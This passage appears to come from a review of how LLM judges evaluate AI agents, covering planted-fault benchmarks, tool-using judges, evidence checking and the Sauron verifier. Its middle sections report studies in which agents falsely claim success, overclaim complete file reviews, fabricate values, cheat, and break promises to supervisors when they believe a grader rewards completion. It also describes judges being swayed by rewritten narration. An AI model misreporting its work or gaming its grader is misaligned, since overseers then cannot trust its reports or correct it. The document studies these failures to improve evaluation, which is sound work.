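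GroundEval is mainly meant to catch correct answers that rest on missing or forbidden evidence, like the lucky guess about subscriptions. None of the three cases shows this, because the agent's answer was wrong each time and checking it against an answer key would have caught the error.

The averages raise another doubt. Flynt also asked the agent the same questions without giving it any tools.

| Test | Answer score without tools | Answer score with tools |
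|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.487 | 0.359 |
| Perspective | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Counterfactual | 0.220 | 0.063 |

The agent did worse with access to the records on two of the three tests, although access should have helped. Flynt warns that a small gap between the two conditions can mean the wording of the questions gives away the answers. Flynt also tested only one agent model and did not compare the program's scores with human judgements, so the claim that this kind of failure is common still lacks good evidence.

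Flynt, who wrote GroundEval, also makes Tenure, a related product that controls which stored information reaches a language model (*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*, 2026). GroundEval's code is published under Tenure's account, and an article on Tenure's website, *LLM-as-Judge Became the Default for Agent Evaluation*, promotes the Silence case. The article reports GroundEval's score as 0.000, which is the score for the answer alone.

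The idea is still useful because, if a team can list where an agent must look, a program can check whether it looked there. Writing the list is hard. A draft based on one run includes only the places the agent visited, so a human reviewer has to notice if an important archive is missing. The program also can't detect evidence that a developer put directly into the agent's prompt, because no tool call retrieved it.

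### Research reports with planted faults

A request such as "summarise the evidence on this treatment" can't have an answer key, because many different reports would be acceptable. This makes both the agent and the judge hard to test. *Time to REFLECT* (Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges by planting faults in existing work and checking whether the judges detected them.

They collected runs and reports from research agents, which search for sources and write long, cited answers. For each test, they chose one step of a run or one passage of a report and confirmed that it lacked a particular fault. A language model then rewrote it to introduce that fault, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators checked that the altered version had the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit caused no other serious problem. The two agreed closely (kappa 0.86).

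This produced 472 pairs: 140 with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report. The originals may contain other faults, but both versions share them, so they shouldn't affect the comparison.

A judge scored each version separately and was correct if it gave the original a higher score. A tie counted as wrong, so a judge can do worse than the 50% expected from chance. The table shows results for judges scoring a whole run or report against a rubric. The "best" column gives the highest result from any of the 14 judges, so different rows can refer to different models.

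| Planted fault | Best judge | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | |
| Summarises results without noticing gaps | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Repeats searches without making progress | 48.3% | 41.4% |
| Invents or leaves out evidence | 38.0% | 33.8% |
| **Tool use** | | |
| Chooses the wrong tool | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Searches for the wrong thing or gets irrelevant results | 59.7% | 55.2% |
| Makes a claim that the retrieved sources don't support | 51.9% | 37.0% |
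| **Final report** | | |
| Misses part of the question or drifts off topic | 43.1% | 39.7% |
| Has false claims, bad citations or too little evidence | 51.8% | 33.7% |
| Is badly written | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Contradicts itself or is poorly organised | 65.5% | 48.3% |

No judge scored above 45.7% across reasoning faults, 54.5% across tool faults or 47.5% across report faults. The judges were best at spotting a wrong choice of tool, although that category had only 11 pairs. They often missed invented evidence and unsupported claims, the faults that matter most to someone relying on the report.

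The test shows that an overall score is a poor way to detect a single serious fault. One bad citation in a long report may not move a score on a five-point scale, even if the judge notices it, so these figures don't mean that judges overlook half of all faults in ordinary use. The faults are also artificial, and the editing model was told to keep them subtle.

Judges did better when they graded one step or passage at a time. The researchers compared the two approaches on four models, using the reasoning faults and the report faults. With a rubric, the results were:

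| Judge | Reasoning: whole run | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole | Report: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Without a rubric, every model also did better when it graded smaller pieces. Part of the gain comes from giving the judge the piece that contains the altered text. In live use nobody knows where the fault is, so the judge would have to grade every step, which costs more and creates more chances for false alarms. Comparing paired versions doesn't measure how many there would be.

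Judges were better at noticing that an answer had drifted off topic when they could read the whole report, but they noticed missing evidence and repeated searches more easily when they read its parts separately. A sensible design would have the judge check claims one by one and then read the whole report for relevance.

Rubrics helped all four models grade reports but had mixed effects when the models graded reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, with a rubric raising its accuracy from 23.2% to 56.9% when it graded reports passage by passage. Judges were less accurate when they had to score the original above all of four to seven faulty versions than when they compared it with just one. Accuracy fell most for reasoning and tool use.

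### Judges that can search and inspect

The judges in *Time to REFLECT* worked from the text in their prompts, but a judge with tools can look for evidence that the text lacks. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports 9 August 2025 as the release date of the latest version of a technical report. A judge without tools replies that it can't confirm the date. A judge with a browser opens the report's page, finds the date 19 September and marks the answer wrong.

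*AJ-Bench* measures how much such access helps, using 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs. Some of the tasks are searches, with "deep" questions that require several linked steps and "wide" ones that require collecting many items. The rest involve files, databases and office documents. For these, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state for the judge to inspect.

For their main comparison, they tested 13 models without tools but, for reasons of cost, only two with them. The table gives F1 scores.

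| Task | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Deep search | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Files | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Databases | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| PowerPoint | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Word | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Excel | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
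| All tasks | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Tools helped both models on every kind of task. GPT-5 mini gained the most on office documents, where the judge could open the finished file, and much less on search tasks.

In absolute terms, GPT-5 mini with tools did little or no better on the file and database runs than a judge that passed every run. Those runs were roughly balanced between successes and failures. If exactly half had succeeded, a judge that passed every run would have had a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

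A better model can also make up for a lack of tools. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 overall, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. On deep search, eight of the 13 models without tools scored between 0.80 and 0.82, about the same as DeepSeek with tools.

Letting the judge take more turns improved its verdicts, especially when the initial limit was low. More reasoning had less consistent effects. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 at its low setting, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high, while DeepSeek did about equally well with and without extended reasoning.

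The results for search tasks need some caution. For the wide searches, the labels treated as correct came from a majority vote of six language models, so a judge could lose marks for disagreeing with a mistake those models shared. The researchers also left out topics that change quickly, such as shopping and travel. If an agent accurately reported an air fare yesterday, a judge checking it today may find a different price.

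### What can be checked and what remains preference

Shi and colleagues also removed office tasks with subjective elements and kept those whose completion a judge could confirm by looking at the result. Real requests often combine subjective requirements with ones a judge can check. For example, a market report can have the right sales figures and still be too long for the person who asked for it.

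| Part of a report | What a judge can check | What remains preference |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | Whether another source would be more persuasive |
| Figures | Whether they match the source and the sums are right | Which figures deserve emphasis |
| Coverage | Whether the report answers every part of the request | How much detail each part needs |
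| Consistency | Whether two statements contradict each other | Which order of argument works best |
| Writing | Whether it meets a stated word limit or format | Whether it is clear, engaging or suitably formal |

Coverage is the hardest of these to classify. A judge can check whether a report discusses five competitors the client named, but if the client asked for "the main competitors", somebody first has to decide which companies count. *Time to REFLECT* includes both kinds of case in its definition of incomplete coverage. A report may miss parts of the question, which a judge can list, or cover parts in too little detail, and how much detail is enough depends on what the reader wants.

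A judge may also fail to check a quality that can be checked. Whether a source supports a claim has a definite answer, yet the judges in *Time to REFLECT* often missed unsupported claims. To grade a citation properly, a judge has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

A judge's error rate can't be measured on matters of preference, because two editors can disagree about whether a report is too long without either being wrong. A team can instead ask the intended readers to rate a sample of reports and compare the judge's ratings with theirs. If the readers disagree widely among themselves, a close match with their average is weak evidence of what any one of them wants.

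Combining factual accuracy and writing quality in one score can hide serious errors. One rubric in *Time to REFLECT* averages 1-to-5 scores for coherence, factual accuracy, specific detail and synthesis. If a fabricated finding lowers the accuracy score from 5 to 3, the average falls by only half a point, and one extra point each for coherence and synthesis would cancel the loss. Requiring a report to pass its factual checks before anyone rates the writing would prevent this.

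## Why an agent's own account can mislead a judge

An agent's narration is its own statement of what happened. In the hotel run, the agent could tell the customer that it had cancelled the booking, regardless of what the booking system had returned. A false statement is as easy to write as a true one, but actually cancelling the booking requires the right tool call and the hotel's confirmation.

Testimony is still useful if the agent claims success much more often after succeeding than after failing. The likelihood ratio measures this:

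LR = P(agent claims success | run succeeded) / P(agent claims success | run failed)

To update the odds that an agent succeeded after it claims success, a judge can multiply the prior odds by the rate at which the agent claims success when it succeeds, divided by the rate at which it does so when it fails. If an agent claims success after every run, this ratio is 1 and the claim is no evidence of success, however confident it sounds. If an agent succeeds on half its tasks and claims success after 95% of its successes and 50% of its failures, the ratio is 1.9, so the claim raises the probability of success only from 50% to 66%.

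### Mistakes, overstatement and deception

A false report can be an honest mistake. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return something unusable. The model never gave a false answer when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its replies were false when the tool reported success and returned a redacted value. In those replies, the model invented a value, repeated the redacted text as the answer, or blamed a restriction that did not exist.

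The model probably failed to recognise the problem in most of these cases, since a model trying to deceive would have had just as much reason to lie after an error message. This reading is supported by the effect of a small change to the prompt. When the model had to write whether the retrieval had worked and only then answer, the overall rate of false replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

An agent can overstate its results, claiming more than the evidence supports, even when it has the right information. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 reported on work with some data missing. The model identified the gap every time it was asked directly whether anything was missing, but none of its 200 ordinary reports mentioned it. Adding an instruction to be honest made no difference. The model may not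 have checked for gaps while writing, so this doesn't prove that it intended to mislead.

Deception is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that the agent had the truth available and misreported it for some advantage. One clue is pressure to report success. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents gave deceptive reports more often when their instructions included such pressure, in all three types of task. In one case, the instructions warned that honestly reporting that the code was unmodified would bring an immediate penalty.

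A judge doesn't need to know whether an agent's false report is a mistake or a lie. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that asserts an action or level of completion contradicted by evidence the agent already had. The definition doesn't mention intent. If booking H-318 is still active, the run failed whether the agent misread the tool result or lied about it. The cause matters more to the developer, because a clearer error message may prevent a misreading but not a lie.

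### The false-success study

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with recorded outcomes on two benchmarks. The larger set, published in June 2026, contained 9,876 τ²-bench customer-service runs by eight model families. The benchmark's programs had marked 1,730 of them as failures.

Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for phrases from two lists: claims of completion, such as "has been processed" or "all set", and admissions or handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A run counted as a false success if its message matched only the first list, as an honest failure if it matched only the second, and as unclear if it matched both or neither.

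| Domain | All runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the phone or account, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one domain works this way and it differs from the others in other respects. The share of false successes also varied by model, with 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

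A human check of 200 runs agreed with the phrase lists on 91.5% of them (kappa 0.86), though it left out the unclear ones. The phrase lists also detect claims of completion without testing whether those claims are false. If an agent cancels a reservation that company policy forbids it to cancel, then correctly reports the cancellation, the run counts as a false success because it failed and the message matches the first list. A judge would need the policy as well as the tool results to detect this failure, since the message agrees with the tool results.

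In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't need to interpret any wording. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, which left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. The agents had written "success" in 1,425 of them, or 75.8%. The models were old, and included GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-3.

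### Five judges and five prompts

Advani then tested whether judges could tell false successes from true ones on τ²-bench. Five models graded runs from a balanced set of 295, using five prompts. Three of the models also received the benchmark's task specification, which lists the expected actions. The table gives AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
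|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| All agent text removed | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Checklist of criteria | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Turn-by-turn review | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| With task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | Not tested | Not tested |

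No combination exceeded 0.65. The last row is the most surprising, because those judges were given the expected actions and still did little better than chance.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the ceiling of 0.65 should not be applied to current models. Im's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that newer judges can do better, though they still make serious errors.

The best judge's score of only 0.54 on AppWorld is weaker evidence against judges than it seems, because the test compared false successes with honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that correctly marked all of them as failures with equal confidence would also have scored about 0.5.

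### Does hiding the narration help?

Advani attributes the judges' poor results to confident closing language. On τ²-bench, three judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed to have completed the task than when it admitted failure. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed.

In a small follow-up test that isolates the effect better, Advani had a model rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's stated reasoning, with its actions and observations fixed, can turn correct failure verdicts into passes.

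Removing the agent's confident language did not improve the judges much, which suggests that this language is not the main problem. Averaged over the five judges, AUROC was 0.53 with the full transcript, 0.56 without the closing message and 0.54 without any agent text. Two of the five did worse without any agent text. With about 100 runs of each kind, a single AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

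The likely reason is that true and false successes both end with similarly confident messages, so removing the message does little to help the judge tell them apart. The judge still has to find the fault in the tool results, as Mohammadi's step-checking judge did.

Hiding narration could prevent some wrong passes even if it doesn't change AUROC. AUROC depends only on how a judge ranks runs, so it would stay the same if every score fell by the same amount. With a fixed pass mark, that fall would turn some passes into fails, including some correct passes. Advani doesn't report the false positive rate with and without narration, which a team would need to decide whether hiding it is worthwhile.

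### Simple classifiers that beat the judges

Advani also trained three programs to tell false successes from true ones. Two count words and pairs of words, giving more weight to terms that appear in few transcripts (a method called TF-IDF). One of these passes the weighted counts to logistic regression, and the other passes them to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The third program is DeBERTa, a small neural language model. The table shows their AUROC on τ²-bench.

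| Test runs | Word counts, logistic regression | Word counts, XGBoost | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| From a model not used in training | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| From tasks not used in training | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| From the other domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

The classifiers worked well on new agent models but poorly on a new domain. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised logistic regression's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company therefore could not rely on a classifier trained on airline calls to work for retail, but it might need only a few hundred labelled runs to adapt it.

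Two checks suggest that the classifiers did more than rediscover the phrases Advani had used to create the labels. Removing the 30 most important terms lowered XGBoost's AUROC by just 0.001, and training on everything except the closing message still gave an AUROC of 0.924.

The mix of domains is a more serious concern. Telecom runs made up 44% of the successful runs but only 15 of the 616 false successes. A rule based on domain alone, treating every telecom run as a success and every other run as a false success, would score about 0.71 on the full collection. The domain mix can't explain the whole result, because the classifier also scored 0.834 on the judges' test set, where the best judge scored 0.640.

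The AppWorld classifier scored 0.953 from the sequence of tool calls alone, but its test runs were the same 1,879 failed runs. It was predicting whether an agent that had failed would report success or admit failure, which a monitor can read directly from the status the agent wrote. The score doesn't measure the harder task of finding false reports among true ones.

Advani's headline comparison is also misleading. Advani reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each flags the same share of runs. At a 10% flag rate, the classifier found 72% of them and the judge found 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most about 22% of them, even if every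 flag is correct.

The classifiers are best used to choose which runs a person or a stronger judge should examine. XGBoost takes about a millisecond per run and a judge takes about four seconds, so XGBoost can screen every run. When it flagged 10% of runs, half of the flags were false alarms. It also learns how failing agents tend to write rather than checking whether a refund exists, so it could stop working if agents begin to write differently.

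### False claims by newer agents

Newer agents make false claims too. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five file-review jobs such as auditing the security of a billing service. The files were short enough for each model to read in full. A program used the tool calls to check whether the agent had seen at least one distinctive line from every file.

In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. A judge compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, as misleading. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports of any model, at 59%.

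The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The researchers chose large, interconnected sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so we can't assume the 80% figure holds for all agent work.

The figure from ordinary work is lower. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions in public repositories and compared each with the record of the work before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). The true share in this sample may be higher, because they did not count claims they could not settle from the records.

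The researchers studied the types of claim using a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Some claims belong to more than one type.

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing a change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
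| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

The miscounted list looks like an honest mistake, since the agent had created four new items. The "Done" report is harder to judge. Most of it was true, because the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch. Only the destination was wrong, but that made the delivery fail. A judge that confirmed the tests and the push could easily have passed the run.

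These shares cover errors that users noticed, so they probably underrepresent subtle ones. In the same study, a detector that compares each claim with the work record clearly outperformed a model simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

Inaccurate self-reporting doesn't seem to be disappearing as agents improve. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,118 episodes in which developers had objected to an agent's work, and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of them. Objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew.

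*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or opening a microwave. Each agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the physical result to identify false claims. The table covers failed attempts by the three most successful configurations.

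| Configuration | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 (70.0%) | 3 (15.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's own software | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 (36.8%) | 11 (28.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 (29.3%) | 18 (43.9%) |

GPT-6 Astra was the most successful configuration and reported its failures most accurately, though 20 failed attempts are too few for a precise rate. All the attempts without a claim in this table ended because the agent ran out of tool calls or simulated time, so a low rate of false claims can mean that an agent rarely got to report at all. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim, but it made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts.

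### What training rewards

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may encourage overclaiming. On an easy task, an agent can do the work and truthfully report it. Harder tasks take more effort to complete, but claiming to have completed them remains easy. If a grader can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it may score an honest report of partial work below a false report of complete work.

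Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

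In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without that tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each copy of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
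| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could behave very honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward.

The experiment shows a risk in using a judge to provide training rewards. If the judge accepts claims without checking them, the agent can raise its score by making better claims without doing better work. The experiment doesn't show that lenient judges caused the false reports in the studies above, and OpenAI never released these versions of o3.

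Rewarding agents for admitting failure might counteract this, but the evidence so far is discouraging. OpenAI reported that training o3 this way on impossible tasks reduced its false claims, but Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

### What narration is good for

A judge that ignored narration would lose useful information. Suppose an agent handling one customer's refund opens another customer's record. This looks like a privacy breach, but if the agent explains that the second customer paid for the booking, the judge can check who paid. The judge also can't grade a lookup task without the agent's reply.

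An agent's narration is also valuable when it goes against the agent's apparent interest. The published counts from *CodeActionBench* show a large difference between claims of success and admissions of failure in all nine configurations.

| Agent's claim | Attempts | Claim was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 247 | 173 (70%) |
| Failure | 74 | 72 (97%) |

Failure was common in this benchmark, which makes admissions of failure more likely to be right. Likelihood ratios remove that effect. When agents reported an outcome, they claimed success after 99% of successes and 51% of failures, a ratio of about 2. They admitted failure after 49% of failures and 1% of successes, a ratio of about 43. The second ratio is rough because it depends on only two mistaken admissions, but the difference is large. Admissions of failure were also more reliable in AppWorld, where all 454 were correct, while 71%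 of the 2,014 reports of success from the same agent designs were false.

Asking an agent for a report can also bring out information it would otherwise omit. *Truthgate* (2026) found coding agents that admitted cheating when asked for a final report. A judge used in training should not score an admitted failure below a concealed one, because that rewards the agent for hiding the most useful part of its narration.

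The best use of narration is to tell the judge where to look. In the hotel example, different statements would lead to different checks.

| Agent's statement | What the judge should look for |
|---|---|
| The booking qualifies for free cancellation | The cancellation terms and deadline in the lookup result |
| I have cancelled the booking | The hotel's confirmation, or the booking's current status |
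| I could not find the booking | The search terms, and any error from the tool |
| I did not check the refund | Whether the customer's request required one |

The agent's final message in the original run should lead the judge to look for a confirmed cancellation, which the transcript doesn't contain. More confident wording in that message shouldn't change the verdict. A team can test this by changing only the wording and grading the run again. If the verdict changes, the judge is relying on the agent's account.

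## How a judge checks claims against evidence

In the hotel run, the agent's closing message is asserted evidence, meaning it rests on the agent's word. Attested evidence comes from observing the task's state, such as by reading a file or taking a screenshot after the action. The judge may use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but it needs attested evidence to conclude that the task succeeded.

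Some newer judges have a version of this rule in their prompts. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called Sauron, whose prompt forbids passing a requirement solely because the agent claimed to have met it. The prompt for VeriCUA-4B, a judge that inspects the agent's computer, goes further by warning that a click on "Save" is not evidence by itself.

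For example, suppose the hotel agent also saved a note to the customer's record, and the judge looked up the booking after the run.

| Item | Kind | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| First lookup: active, free cancellation until 6 p.m. | Attested | The booking's status and terms before the agent acted |
| The agent's call to the cancellation tool | Attested | The agent tried to cancel |
| Tool result: request received, awaiting the hotel's confirmation | Attested | The booking system received the request |
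| The agent's saved note: "Cancelled, no charge" | Asserted | The agent wrote the note |
| The agent's final message: the booking is cancelled | Asserted | The agent told the customer this |
| The judge's own lookup: still active | Attested | The cancellation had not taken effect by then |

The saved note is the easiest item to misclassify, because it is only the agent's own claim but sits in a database alongside reliable records. Signed records, which the next section covers, can help a judge tell who wrote each item.

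A judge can also check some requirements from the final message alone. If the agent must tell the customer about the refund, the message shows whether it did, but not whether the refund exists.

### Relevant, direct and sufficient evidence

Attested evidence can still fail to support a claim. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, set out three tests for evidence as part of FeedbackTrace, a collection of 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. A model reads the session up to the objection, identifies the decision that the user should have been asked to confirm, and cites evidence for it. Two judge models then grade the cited evidence as a set:

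- It is relevant if it supports at least one fact that the claim needs, without contradicting the claim on a critical point. The paper's word for this is "valid".
- It is direct if it establishes those facts without relying on events outside the set.
- It is sufficient if it covers every fact that the claim needs.

Evidence that passes all three tests scores 1. Relevant evidence that fails at least one of the other two tests scores 0.5, and irrelevant evidence scores 0.

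A judge might check the claim that the agent cancelled H-318 before the free cancellation deadline. The first lookup is relevant and directly establishes the deadline, but it isn't sufficient because it doesn't show whether the agent cancelled. The call to the cancellation tool is relevant but indirect, since only the system's response can show whether the call worked. The lookup and a confirmation timed before 6 p.m. would together be sufficient.

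Models often fail these tests. When eight models read the plain session history, their average evidence scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.59. Longer sessions were harder. Three of the models cited at least one reference item in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42% of the longest third. All eight ran with reasoning turned off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning. The drop on longer sessions still suggests that a judge should search a long record for relevant evidence instead of reading it all at once.

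### Sauron, step by step

Sauron grades a run against a rubric, using the final state of the environment and the transcript. It has five steps.

1. **Group the criteria.** A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence, with up to 12 in a group. Another call to the same model writes a short summary of the run, which can suggest where to look but can't count as evidence. A separate investigator, also a model, then takes each group.
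2. **Search the state and transcript.** The full record stays outside the investigator's prompt. The investigator searches for likely places and then reads a specific value, passage or event. Each response has a limit of 24,000 characters.
3. **Propose a claim.** The investigator submits each claim as a = (x, t, ℓ), where x is the claim, t is its type and ℓ is the location of its source. There are 12 types, including a stored value and the order of two events.
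4. **Check the claim.** A program retrieves the source from ℓ. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value, the program compares the two. If it needs interpretation, a separate model call decides whether the source fully supports it. That call sees only the claim and the cited material, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. A rejected claim goes back to the investigator with a reason.
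5. **Give the verdict.** The investigator proposes "met" or "unmet" and lists the verified claims behind the proposal. Sauron accepts the verdict only if those claims support it, and saves a receipt with the claims and their sources.

Sauron has extra rules for claims that something is absent. A search with no matches doesn't count as proof. To establish that the agent never used a certain tool, the program checks every recorded tool call. If the investigator runs out of budget, any criteria still undecided count as unmet (discussed in a later section).

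In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The transcript contains 51 events and the rubric has 30 criteria, including these three:

| Criterion | What the investigator finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | The stored value is $20,000 | Met |
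| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | The report has $1,147 and the account data has $1,832.48 | Unmet |
| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | The lookup came before the report | Met |

The judge can check the first criterion using only the final state, and the third using only the transcript. The second requires both, because the saved report is in the final state and the account data is in the transcript. Comparing the two shows that the report understates the Amazon spending by $685.48.

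The investigator uses the same Chase lookup for the second and third criteria but gives each its own verdict. The agent looked up the right account but saved the wrong total, so a judge that checked only for the lookup would have missed the error.

### How well Sauron works

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal assistant agent, with human labels for 2,586 criteria. They compared it with *Agent-as-a-Judge* and three other verifiers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. Gandalf inspects the final environment with tools, Archipelago compares the environment before and after the run, and Autorubric reads only the request and the agent's response. F1 here measures how well each verifier finds unmet criteria, which were about 30% of the total.

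| Verifier | Evidence besides the response | F1 | Unmet criteria passed | Met criteria failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and transcript | 0.96 | 21 | 44 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | 60 | 64 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 131 | 557 | $76 |
| *Agent-as-a-Judge* | Final state and transcript | 0.52 | 111 | 1,093 | $235 |

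Sauron passed about 3% of the unmet criteria, and Autorubric passed 17%. Most of Autorubric's errors were failing criteria that the agent had met, probably because a short reply leaves out much of the agent's work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* did worst despite having access to both sources. It was designed for code generation, so this may not be a fair test, but the result shows that access to evidence isn't enough to make a judge accurate.

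The researchers also tested Sauron with parts removed, on a smaller set of 860 criteria. Removing the transcript lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the check on each claim lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Reading the right sources therefore accounts for more of Sauron's accuracy than checking each claim does. Putting the whole transcript in the prompt raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost, so searching the transcript mainly saves money.

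A second test used 637 pairs of runs, each with a faulty and a clean version. The faults included deleted tool calls, invented claims and changed database values. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Many of the faults were visible only in the transcript, so the researchers also gave the full transcript to two of the other verifiers. Autorubric then caught 84% of the faults with a 13% false alarm rate, and Gandalf caught 74% with a 7% rate. Both did especially badly when the agent's report conflicted with the final state. Sauron did worst at catching actions in the wrong order, where Autorubric with the full transcript did better.

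If only 5% of cases were faulty and these rates held, about 72% of Sauron's flags would be right.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. On TRAIL, an existing benchmark of errors made by agents, Sauron found 73% of the error locations in general-assistant runs and 43% in coding runs. It identified both the location and the type of error for 44% and 10%, respectively. These results were better than those of the two verifiers it was compared with.

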